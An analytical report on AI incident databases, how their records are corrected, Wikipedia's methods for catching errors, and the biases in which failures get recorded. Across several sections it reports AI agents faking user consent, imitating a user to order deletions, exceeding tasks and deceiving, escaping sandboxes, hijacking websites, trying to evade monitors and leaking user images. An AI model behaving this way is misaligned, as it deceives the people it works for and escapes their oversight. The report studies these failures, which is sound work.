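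It is hard to say why the count fell and recovered. Developers may have fixed some faults and introduced others with new models, or users may have tired of posting about familiar failures until new stories renewed their interest. The Observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public, according to the Ukrainian news report *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (InternetUA, 2026).

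In some of the recent incidents Sina describes, agents inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent. In another, an agent imitated its user's writing style to fake an order to delete source code. Most of the incidents caused no major harm. Such cases are useful even without a reliable count, because developers can try to reproduce them and engineers can change a system so that typed approval alone no longer authorises a deletion.

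The OECD's automated monitor logged the original study as a single incident, and later did the same with the July figures. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) says that the 700 cases "confirm realized harm", although CLTR had described most of the harms as limited, minor or easy to reverse. In the entry on the July figures, the software goes further and lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms.

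CLTR expects to find many more transcripts on Reddit and GitHub. GitHub could be particularly useful because programmers who report a fault there often include the software version and the steps that led to it, and the developers may reply in public. But X already over-represents technology workers and AI enthusiasts, and adding Reddit and GitHub would do little to reveal failures in hospitals, schools or government offices.

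Logs and developers' own documents are stronger evidence than posts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. METR scored overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task) separately from deception, and reports that 25 cases involved both. It found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs.

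This catalogue also has selection problems. METR chose the most interesting cases from more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's documents, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. METR also cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

Developers can see far more incidents than either METR or CLTR. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and other companies had identified tens of thousands of incidents involving agents, most with no known harm outside the company. This count is not comparable with CLTR's 698, because a company can search its own logs for events that no user noticed. But social-media posts and company logs could support each other. A post on X gives a date, a product and often the exact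 words an agent wrote, which a developer can use to look for the session in its logs. CLTR can find such posts within minutes, while the logs still exist.

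## Correcting records after publication

An incident record can become wrong after an editor publishes it, for example when a newspaper retracts its story or a company admits something it had denied. Other records are wrong from the start and nobody notices. Wikipedia has dealt with both problems on a huge scale. Anyone can edit most of its articles without asking first, so volunteers have to find and undo mistakes after publication.

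### How Wikipedia's editors find and undo mistakes

Wikipedia keeps every version of an article and shows who made each change. An editor who spots a bad change can revert to the previous version in one step, so repairing damage usually takes less effort than causing it. In contrast, the false vulnerability reports that people sent to curl took more effort to deal with than to write.

Reverting only helps once somebody has noticed the error, and each part of Wikipedia's system is good at catching different errors.

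| Part | How it works | What it catches best |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | Volunteers check new articles and recent changes | Hoaxes, advertising and nonsense |
| Watchlists | Editors see recent changes to the articles they follow | Subtle errors in subjects they know |
| Automatic scoring | Software estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging | Suspicious edits that a person should read |
| ClueBot NG | A program reverts vandalism without waiting for a person | Insults, gibberish and other obvious damage |
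| Sourcing rule | Editors may remove claims that no published source supports | Rumours and inventions |
| Talk pages | Editors discuss disputed changes beside the article | Misread sources and one-sided summaries |
| Page protection | Administrators limit who can edit an article for a time | Repeated vandalism and editing disputes |

If someone replaces a politician's Wikipedia biography with an insult, the bot ClueBot NG will probably remove the insult before anyone reads it. But changing the birth year from 1941 to 1947 looks like an ordinary edit, and the error may stay until someone who follows the article checks the source. Automatic scoring has the same weakness. Many of the models in ORES, a scoring system for Wikipedia edits, look for signals such as curse words and slurs, according to Wikimedia's *Laughing ORES to death with regular expressions and fake threads*.

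ClueBot NG uses machine learning to find vandalism on Wikipedia. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that it reverted more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, with a median delay of five seconds, but that such programs catch only the most blatant cases. Administrators can switch it off by changing one wiki page to "False", as Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* explains. Any program that edits public records without human review should have a similar switch.

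Wikipedia's sourcing rule is strictest for living people. Its editors tightened the policy after libel cases, including one over a false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler was once thought to have been involved in the Kennedy assassinations. The policy tells editors to remove contentious, poorly sourced claims about living people immediately and discuss them later. Editors follow the general rules on sources less closely. Wikipedia prefers secondary sources, which analyse or report on original documents, but *WikiSym 2013 retrospective* (2013), published in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, describes a study in which only about 53% of 500 sampled citations were secondary.

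### How long errors survive

ClueBot NG, a Wikipedia bot that reverts vandalism, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated the outages as natural experiments and found that bad edits took almost twice as long to be reverted. Editors and other tools reverted a smaller share of edits during the outages but caught up later. According to The Signpost, most bot reverts come within a minute of the edit, and no other tool took over those early reverts.

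Vandals presumably didn't choose when the bot failed, so this comparison is more convincing than most before-and-after studies. But it only covers damage that somebody eventually reverted, so a false birth year that nobody noticed would not appear in the results.

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 articles about invented people, places or events that had passed through Wikipedia's patrol and that editors later deleted as hoaxes. Editors flagged 90% of them within an hour of the patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. One in a hundred lasted more than a year.

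A Wikipedia hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Editors gave "good article" status to a hoax about an imaginary "Bicholim conflict", which kept it for five years. These figures probably understate the problem because the study could include only hoaxes that had been discovered. They also cover only entirely false articles, since Wikipedia has no label for a single false fact in an otherwise correct article.

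Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Twenty-four hoaxes each received more than 10,000 views before anyone exposed them. Most readers want to learn about a subject and have no reason to check whether it exists.

Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without looking anything up. People were right 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and tended to trust articles with proper formatting. A program was right 86% of the time because it also used the author's editing history and whether other articles mentioned the subject. Patrollers seem to have judged by appearance too, since the 960 genuine articles they wrongly flagged as hoaxes tended to have few links and little formatting.

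The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives every record the same layout, with a title, named parties and risk labels, so an incident based on one anonymous post can look as well established as one based on a court's findings.

### Strict checking drives volunteers away

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. To find out why, Halfaker and colleagues sampled 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Volunteers judged whether each newcomer's first edits were vandalism, mischief, well-meant but unsuccessful, or valuable. They couldn't see when the edits were made, so they couldn't apply a harsher standard to later years.

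The share of newcomers in the two good categories stayed fairly steady from 2006, but experienced editors treated these newcomers more harshly. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of good newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

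Each of those percentages describes only about 80 people, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A statistical model of all 1,708 good newcomers gives stronger evidence. After adjusting for when people joined and how much they edited, those with a reverted edit had about 40% lower odds of staying. Reverts by automated or semi-automated tools seemed to lower the odds further, but the estimate is so imprecise that the additional effect could be slight or very large.

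The study can't prove that reverts made people leave. Articles were also becoming longer and harder to improve, which may have frustrated newcomers in other ways. But how editors rejected newcomers' work probably mattered. When new editors went to a talk page to discuss a revert, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Users of Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied 7% of the time on average. Newcomers also tried 2,250 times to start a discussion with bots, which couldn't answer.

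The Signpost (2020) describes a long decline in contributors to Wikipedia's largest language editions, even as readership grew, and warns that fewer editors means less capacity to maintain quality. AIID has a similar reason to be polite to people whose submissions it rejects. *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reports that half of the database's editors active at the time had earned their positions by submitting many good incidents. A two-sentence explanation of what a rejected report lacked might take an editor three minutes and could keep a contributor who would later correct dozens of records.

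### When an error becomes its own source

Wikipedia's sourcing rule can fail when a published source takes its information from Wikipedia. Someone adds a false claim to a Wikipedia article, and a journalist copies it without saying where it came from. Another editor then cites the journalist's article as proof. The claim now has a respectable source, and anyone who tries to remove it appears to be contradicting published evidence.

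A hoaxer invented an Aboriginal Australian god called "Jar'Edo Wens" on Wikipedia, and at least one nonfiction book listed it as real before the hoax came to light in 2015. A Wikipedia editor could have cited that book as evidence for the false entry.

Hoaxers also seem to create false support for their articles by mentioning the invented subject elsewhere in Wikipedia. Kumar and colleagues studied hoaxes that lasted at least a month and had regular readers. When another article had already mentioned the subject, the first mention appeared less than an hour before the hoax in 24% of cases, compared with under 5% for legitimate articles. Anonymous users made 45% of these first mentions, compared with 19% for legitimate articles, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that many were the hoaxers themselves.

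An incident database could have the same problem. Suppose a reporter relied on Axis Intelligence's unsupported entry on State v. Smith and wrote that a chatbot had invented the two false citations in the defence brief. An AIID editor could then cite that article as evidence of AI involvement, even though it contained no new evidence about the case.

Atherton and McGregor advise editors to avoid "derivative rewrites that add no reporting", which would prevent many cases where editors confirm a record with articles based on that record. An editor can also check whether each source adds facts that weren't already in the database. An article published after the record is still good evidence if the reporter interviewed a witness or obtained a document. If it contains only facts already in the record, the editor shouldn't treat it as confirmation.

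### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Language models have made it easier to produce well-formatted falsehoods that people struggle to recognise. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete an article without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed a model's output. These signs include references that don't exist and phrases addressed to the person who wrote the prompt. In 2026, editors voted 40 to 2 to ban content generated by language models, according to Barrientos in *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*.

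In the first week of March 2026, Tom, the agent in that headline, began writing Wikipedia articles on subjects such as scalable oversight. It disclosed on its user page that it used AI. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that editors accepted some of its changes before one editor flagged an article as probable model output, around 6 March. When editors questioned the agent on its talk page, it admitted that it had not applied for bot approval, and an administrator blocked it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a later post in which the agent protested that its edits "cited verifiable sources".

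That may well have been true, but the administrator didn't need to settle it. Checking every sentence and citation could take volunteers far longer than the program took to write them. Requiring approval first puts the burden on the program's owner, but it also excludes some correct text.

A complete ban would suit incident databases less well, because OECD AIM consists largely of machine-written summaries and AIID's editors may use AI for research. Atherton and McGregor instead forbid editors to rely on an AI-generated citation, quotation, date or web address without opening the source. Incident databases could adopt bot approval more easily. Someone who wanted to submit incidents automatically could first send 50, and editors could check them all before deciding whether to accept more.

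### AIID's rules for changing a record

When new facts emerge about an incident, AIID's editors may attach another report, correct the named parties or rewrite the description. Atherton and McGregor tell them to rewrite it only if the essential event, harm or role of AI has changed, so that the record doesn't turn into a news digest.

Editors face a harder decision when later reporting undermines the record itself, for instance by showing that a forensic report was forged. They should stop adding reports or revise the record to show the uncertainty. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, they may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. According to the guide, editors shouldn't keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it.

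The guide also tells editors to correct errors transparently and to add a note whenever they change the boundaries of an incident. Other notes are optional, and editors should keep them brief and rare. Readers can look for changes through the "View History" link on each incident page, but someone who returns to a page after a correction may see no sign that its claims have changed.

Merging two names is much harder to undo than a Wikipedia edit. If a merger turns out to be wrong, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop, save the affected record numbers and leave the repair to someone who can restore the underlying database, because creating replacement entries could make things worse. Before an unusual merger, editors should write down both names, their record numbers and an example of an affected incident.

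Merged entries leave a redirect, but the guide doesn't specify what should replace an incident that editors remove because AI wasn't involved. A short withdrawal notice with a date and a reason would be better than an empty page. Researchers with an older copy of the data could then see that the record was wrong and hadn't just moved.

Corrections to AIID don't reach snapshots that people have already downloaded, or the charts and labels based on them. The guide asks editors who work from a snapshot to check important findings against the live site. An editor can do this for one record, but a researcher with 1,500 records can't reopen them all. AIID could help by publishing a list of every withdrawn, merged or substantially changed incident, which a researcher's software could apply in seconds.

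AIID plans to audit old records, but its ranked priorities concern names and tags. Editors should first replace uninformative "Unknown" labels, then merge duplicate names, then move products out of the fields for developers and deployers. The guide also mentions weak dates and overconfident titles, but it has no schedule for checking whether the claims in old records are still correct. It treats large historical clean-ups as separate projects, so an old record that doesn't meet the current rules can remain for years.

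### Two AIID records after their sources came into doubt

Ars Technica's story about the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was online from 2:40 to 4:22 pm on 13 February 2026. AIID's report under Incident 1373 contains the text of Ars Technica's retraction notice, so a reader can't mistake the story's false quotations for evidence. AIID also has a separate incident about the article, which includes *Editor's Note* (2026), where Ars Technica admits publishing "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". The title of that incident still contains the phrase "Purportedly AI-Generated Text". AIID's rules call for direct wording once a company has admitted an event, so "purportedly" should probably be removed, but this is a small fault and the correction otherwise worked.

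A much older record is still uncorrected. In 2017, *Even Good Bots Fight* counted how often Wikipedia's bots reverted one another and interpreted the reverts as conflict. It found that bots on English Wikipedia had each reverted another bot 105 times on average over ten years, and one news report in the AI Incident Database (AIID) repeats this finding. Newspapers wrote of bots waging war, and AIID recorded the reported conflict as an incident in which Wikipedia's AI system allegedly harmed the Wikimedia Foundation and Wikipedia's editors and users.

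Most of these reverts were routine. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* explains that maintenance often requires one bot to undo another's work. For example, a bot may add a date to a note asking for a citation, and a later edit may remove the whole paragraph, without any conflict between the two. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the study in November of that year and examined what the bots had been doing. They describe a bot that removed work that dozens of others had maintained for years, which would look like a 20-day attack to anyone who only counted reverts.

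The AI Incident Database (AIID) still describes the bots in *Incident 7* as ones that "clash with each other" in feedback loops. The record's six attached reports are all from news outlets and don't include the replication. CSET's annotators wrote on the same page that the bots probably didn't use machine learning and that "nobody experienced any harm". If they are right, the record fails at least two of AIID's five tests for an incident.

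The doubt appears only in that note. The MIT taxonomy's machine-assigned label places Incident 7 under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", and an analyst who downloads those labels will count it as an AI failure. One such record hardly affects a total of more than 1,800, but it suggests that AIID lacks a routine for passing on corrections, because the refutation was public and reviewers had written their doubts on the page itself.

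### Who would check an incident record?

Wikipedia's methods depend on having many volunteers and sources that they can check, and AIID has fewer of both. It has fewer than one named contributor for every ten incidents, so most records are unlikely to have anyone watching them. The best evidence about an AI failure is also often in a company's private logs, so people who read a record about a chatbot's bad advice may be unable to find out what the chatbot actually wrote.

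Software could do some of the missing readers' work. AIID stores the text of each attached article, so a program could compare the stored copies with the originals every month and alert an editor to a correction, retraction or missing page. With roughly 6,000 reports, this would need little computing power. Many alerts would concern trivial edits, and an editor would have to read the rest, but that would still be easier than rereading every article.

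The program wouldn't have caught the error in Incident 7, because later research could refute the incident's newspaper articles without any change to their text. A person has to look for such errors. If each record took 15 minutes, checking all 1,800 would take 450 hours, and checking a random sample of 100 would take 25. If ten of the sampled records were outdated, AIID could estimate that roughly 4% to 16% of all its records were, and decide whether a full review was worth the effort.

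### Replies from companies and people harmed

One well-informed reader with a strong reason to read a particular record may do more to correct it than thousands of casual readers. A company that AIID names as the developer of a harmful system will want to correct anything unfair, and it may have the logs to prove its case. People who suffered the harm know details that no journalist reported.

Companies will mostly seek corrections to the mistakes that hurt them. Suppose a company appears in 100 records, of which ten are too harsh and ten too lenient. It persuades the editors to fix eight of the harsh ones and doesn't mention the lenient ones. The number of errors falls from 20 to 12, but ten of the remaining 12 favour the company, so the records are more accurate but also more biased. Large companies with staff to monitor their reputation would also benefit more than small ones, which would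 distort any comparison between them.

People who were harmed also have an interest in what a record says. A person suing a company may want the record to describe the allegation as strongly as possible, while one who has settled may have agreed not to discuss it. Many harmed people never learn that a record exists, particularly when AIID lists them only as members of a group, such as "job applicants".

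Wikipedia asks people with a conflict of interest to propose changes on the talk page and let an uninvolved editor decide. Incident databases could adopt almost the same rule. A company that disputes a report about its system would submit its objection and evidence, an uninvolved editor would accept or reject it, and the database would publish the request and the decision. Publishing them would make it harder for companies to win changes through private pressure and would let outsiders see whether editors treated everyone alike.

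A right of reply is useful when the evidence is private and the editor can't tell whether an allegation is true. The editor could leave the allegation unchanged and print a short, dated statement from the company beside it. This statement shouldn't count as a correction, since a company can easily deny a true allegation. If the company later let an independent investigator see its logs, the editor could revise the record itself.

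The AI Incident Database (AIID) has no obvious place for such a statement. Its category for incident responses covers concrete actions, such as suspending a system or paying compensation, so a simple denial doesn't fit, though an editor could attach it as a report. The site's *Contact and Follow* page has an email address for collaboration and a place to report faults in the site's code, but no separate route for people who dispute a record. AIID could easily add a form where people say which statement is wrong, give their evidence, and explain their connection to the event.

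Someone who requests privacy, such as a fraud victim who asks the editors to remove their name, shouldn't have to prove that the record is wrong. AIID's guide already recommends a general description over the name of a private person whose identity adds nothing to the record. Replacing the name with "elderly scam victims" leaves the incident and the count unchanged.

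## Which failures never reach the databases

Editors can correct a record only if somebody has created one. Most AI failures probably never get that far, and those that do are far from a random sample. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel, in which a failure has to pass one filter after another. With small changes to their list, the filters are:

- Noticing: somebody sees that something went wrong.
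- Recognition: they realise that an AI system was involved.
- Speaking: someone who knows about the failure tells an outsider.
- Publication: a news outlet, court, regulator or company makes it public.
- Discovery: a submitter or editor finds the published account.
- Acceptance: the event fits the database's rules.

The effects of the six filters multiply. Suppose that robotaxi crashes and unfair credit decisions happened equally often, but a crash had a 90% chance of passing each filter and an unfair credit decision had a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes would reach the database but only 1.6% of the credit decisions, a ratio of 34 to 1. These percentages are only an illustration, but moderate differences at each filter can produce a very lopsided collection.

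If an American chatbot produces something shocking and the exchange goes viral, a database will probably record it, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Their example of a failure with little chance of being recorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has described the pattern.

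### Harms that people don't notice or trace to AI

Evidence about unnoticed failures is indirect because nobody can count them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 incidents involving children, argues that slow harms are probably under-counted. When a child gradually comes to depend on a chatbot, there is seldom a specific, dated event to report. None of the 1,331 records contains a child's own account, because each story came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. A harm that no adult noticed was therefore unlikely to be recorded.

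People may also miss a failure when a system does nothing. Atherton's roundup of AIID's additions for May to July 2026 includes an incident involving Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones. The system reportedly underestimated the earthquake that struck Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, in February 2023 and did not send urgent warnings to millions of people. A phone that stays silent gives its owner no sign that software has misjudged an earthquake. AIID added the incident more than three years after the earthquake.

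Other people know they were harmed but not that AI played a part. Someone who loses their savings to a deepfake usually learns afterwards that the video was fake, but a rejected job applicant may never find out that software scored their application. Atherton's roundup puts 27 of the quarter's 148 new incidents under scams and impersonation and only five under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. One of the five is an allegation that hiring tools from Eightfold AI secretly scored applicants. Scams may be more common, but these numbers can't establish that, because people who don't know they were scored can't report it.

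*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 AIID incidents by who was harmed. One group was people who encountered an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job or shopping. In 32% of the incidents that harmed this group, no developer was identified in the records, and in another 25% the developer was a different organisation from the one using the system. Somebody had already recognised that AI was involved in these incidents, so the developer is probably even harder to identify in incidents that nobody reported.

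### What AI companies know about their own systems

Many failures stop at the third filter because the people who know about them work for the company responsible. The figure of tens of thousands of incidents at AI companies comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a September 2026 Axios article based on unnamed sources. The sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were still investigating, and that many of the incidents were not yet public.

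Each incident in this total was an episode in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", such as escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment), hijacking a website or trying to get round a monitor. The total includes successful and unsuccessful attempts, from both internal tests and real use. In some tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm in the real world.

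A system that runs often enough can produce many failures even if it rarely misbehaves. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs where it could not complete its task any other way. A million test runs at that rate would yield 15,000 attempts without affecting any customers.

The companies' tens of thousands of incidents therefore can't be compared with AIID's 1,800 to estimate how many failures AIID misses, because most of them would not meet AIID's requirement of harm or near harm. A useful comparison would count only the incidents outside tests that hurt someone or nearly did, and Mills doesn't give that number. Some of the companies' incidents did have consequences. In the days before the article, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and had breached an Australian government website.

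### What listed companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks and events in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Two studies used these filings to measure how often companies report AI failures themselves.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and could match 307 of them to 21 listed American companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific mention they found.

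| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A resulting lawsuit, investigation or other legal matter | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the rest, it matched one or the other. For example, a company might warn that chatbots can make mistakes without mentioning that its own chatbot had just made a serious one.

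Two of the four incidents that companies identified were expensive. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi company. By contrast, none of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared in the filings, either directly or through a legal consequence. Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing for 40 of the unreported incidents to check whether their search terms had missed any disclosures, and found none.

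This doesn't prove that the companies hid anything improperly. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad answer from a chatbot costs a company the size of Alphabet almost nothing. They may also have discussed an incident in a blog post or on an earnings call, neither of which the study covered. Because every incident was already in AIID, the study can't show how many failures never became public. It does show that filings can't replace journalism as a source. An editor relying on filings alone would have found four of the 307 incidents, or seven by following up the legal cases.

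Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, reached a similar result with more data. They combined incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and OECD AIM and compared 1,901 of them with companies' filings from before and after each incident. The companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

The study also found that companies' filings had mentioned the general type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for instance, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the Turkish one.

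Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies mostly disclose failures that could cost them money. A harm spread across the public may leave no individual with grounds to sue, so it poses less financial risk. The pattern of disclosures fits this explanation, but the researchers did not observe what each incident cost the company.

The share of incidents whose risk type was missing from the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But general warnings are of little use to an incident database, which needs reports of specific events. Both studies also leave out privately held companies, although OpenAI accounts for more incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' data than any listed company except Alphabet.

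### Does liability keep companies silent?

AIID's founder hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents to a shared pool, but they mostly haven't. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) attributes this to liability law. A person who sues for damages has to show harm, and an incident catalogue lists harms. Opposing lawyers can also demand internal documents, so an honest account of a failure may become evidence against the company that wrote it. This gives the companies that understand a failure best the most reason not to write about it.

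McGregor says the risk is growing. In March 2026, an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social-media addiction, a verdict that could affect about 2,000 similar pending lawsuits. McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but the public would still have no record of the incidents.

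The argument is plausible but rests on incentives. McGregor doesn't name a company that stopped recording failures for fear of a lawsuit, and Mills's report suggests that AI companies record many, at least in testing. Liability may discourage companies from sharing these records, or from calling an event a "harm", more than it discourages them from keeping records. They also have other reasons to stay silent, such as protecting their reputation and avoiding the cost of preparing a public account.

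Companies seldom volunteer information to AIID. In 2023, its editors began tagging official responses from developers and users of AI systems. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports with this tag and found that 97% did not meet AIID's own definition, which requires a company to acknowledge the incident proactively and directly. Many were reactions from victims or lawmakers, and others were statements that a journalist or regulator had requested.

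Lawsuits also make failures public. Atherton notes in an earlier roundup that AIID's records include a case filed in January 2026 alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a Colorado man's suicide. Without the lawsuit, people outside the family and OpenAI might never have learned of those conversations. Stronger liability could therefore reduce voluntary reports but produce more court documents, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger. Court documents would also be biased towards people who can find a lawyer and harms that a court can compensate.

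### What journalists choose to cover

Journalists don't publish every failure they hear about. Richards and colleagues point out that news stories tend to concern surprising or controversial events, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly complain that technical failures such as scheming are scarce in news coverage.

What counts as surprising also changes. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) used software to group AIID's news reports by similarity and topic in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student project published on AIID's blog. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent groups between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of robots then declined, and by 2019 more reports concerned effects on society, such as those of predictive policing. ChatGPT and other generative AI produced another surge in coverage in 2023.

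The analysis covers only articles that reached AIID, so it can't separate a change in journalists' interests from a change in what people submitted. This matters for 2022, when AIID took in fewer reports. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to a limitation in data collection, not to a decline in incidents, but someone who saw only the annual totals might have concluded that AI had become safer.

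Attention can also distort trends in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that more public interest in AI leads to more recorded incidents, while growing familiarity makes each routine failure less newsworthy. It says the second effect is probably much stronger but doesn't measure either. The OECD reports that incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share could mean that AI is failing less often relative to how much it is used, or that journalists are writing many more stories about AI investments and products.

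Differences in how much companies disclose also skew the record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes reports. One independent research site supplies more records than any other source, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible than companies that say little. The catalogue seldom includes safeguards that worked. Ranking companies by such data could therefore penalise those that disclose more.

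### How editors' searches shape the counts

A newspaper may report a failure years before anyone adds it to a database. *Initial Collection Methodology*, published by the AI Incident Database (AIID), describes how research assistant Sam Yoon searched for the database's first collection. Yoon started with links that two earlier collectors had gathered, took search terms from them, and opened relevant links on the first three pages of Google's results. This quickly found well-known cases, but it favoured events similar to those already on the list and pages that Google ranked highly.

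Most contributors now work more passively. AIID told Mengesha and colleagues in correspondence that the majority submit an incident after seeing an article about it, though some use keyword alerts or translation tools. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents that AIID held in May 2024. Four named individuals had submitted about half of them. The Guardian supplied more reports than any other outlet, followed by The Verge and The New York Times.

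AIID had no field for country, so Agarwal and Nene used AIAAIC to compare countries. Of its 905 incidents, 46.9% were listed under the United States, 6.5% under the United Kingdom, 5.9% under China and 2.3% under India. India has more than four times the population of the United States but a twentieth as many recorded incidents.

Part of this difference may be real, since American companies built many of the systems and Americans adopted some of them early. AIAAIC's country field can also refer to where an incident originated rather than the place it mainly affected. An American product that harms people abroad may appear under the United States, so the 46.9% is not the share of victims who live there. But failures are probably not so rare in India, and the reliance on English-language news is an obvious explanation for the difference.

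AIID's ranking of deployers, the organisations that used the systems, also depends partly on how visible their failures are. In May 2024, the most frequently named were Tesla with 39 incidents, Facebook with 36, Google with 28, Amazon with 21 and OpenAI with 20. Cruise had 12, more than half as many as Amazon, although it operated only about 950 vehicles in late 2023. A robotaxi crash happens on a public street, often in front of witnesses, and may lead to an official investigation, whereas few outsiders would see software fail in an Amazon warehouse.

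AIID's quarterly roundups provide the clearest evidence of the effect of searching. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, and 109 from February to April 2026. It added 148 from May to July, 36% more than in the previous quarter.

During the February–April quarter, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans for incidents that AIID had missed. The new records include purportedly AI-generated scam videos and advertisements from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, many promoting medical products. One video from 2023 used the likeness of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. These cases had passed the first four filters, since local outlets had already covered them, and were missing only because no submitter had found them.

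Atherton then searched back through Kosovo's local press after reading about AI-generated videos around the country's election. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Six of the 15 are dated 2025, so the search also raised the total for a year that had already ended.

The effect on individual categories was larger. Atherton's roundup lists 25 incidents of political influence and misinformation for May to July, compared with 16 in the closest category of the previous roundup. Fourteen of the 25 came from Kosovo. Without them, the apparent rise of more than half would have been a fall of almost a third, to 11. The earlier total includes a Bulgarian case, so neither number is a clean baseline. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

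Targeted searches are still worthwhile, because people in Kosovo were exposed to these videos whether or not anyone in the United States had heard of them. But AIID could add a field that shows how each report was found, with values such as "ordinary submission", "keyword alert" and "targeted search". An analyst could then exclude reports from the Kosovo search when comparing quarters and include them when studying election videos.

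Even a failure that an editor finds may not fit the database's rules. Agarwal and Nene list six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and argue that three might not count as incidents under other definitions. One is about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, and the other two are about companies that trained models on other people's material. AIID's original collection left out hypothetical cases, academic cases, and cases without real harm.

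### Is an incomplete archive misleading?

Critics argue that news-based databases can mislead people about which dangers matter most. An official who divided a safety budget by AIID's categories would spend far more on scams than on secret scoring of job applicants, perhaps only because scam victims know what happened to them. Other critics, whom Richards and colleagues cite, are more concerned that news articles contain too little technical detail for engineers to avoid repeating a mistake.

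AIID's maintainers can answer that they never promised a complete count. According to the page about the original collection, the database represents "public incidents" and not every incident known to the industry. Atherton describes the records as a fraction of what happens, which often goes unreported. Researchers can still use an archive like this to learn what kinds of failure exist, but not how common they are.

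In June 2026, however, McGregor called AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". Readers who take this literally will use the database for the comparisons that Atherton warns against. McGregor also notes with pride that The Guardian relied on AIID's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. Deepfake fraud may well have reached that scale, but showing this requires evidence from outside the database, such as figures from banks or the police.

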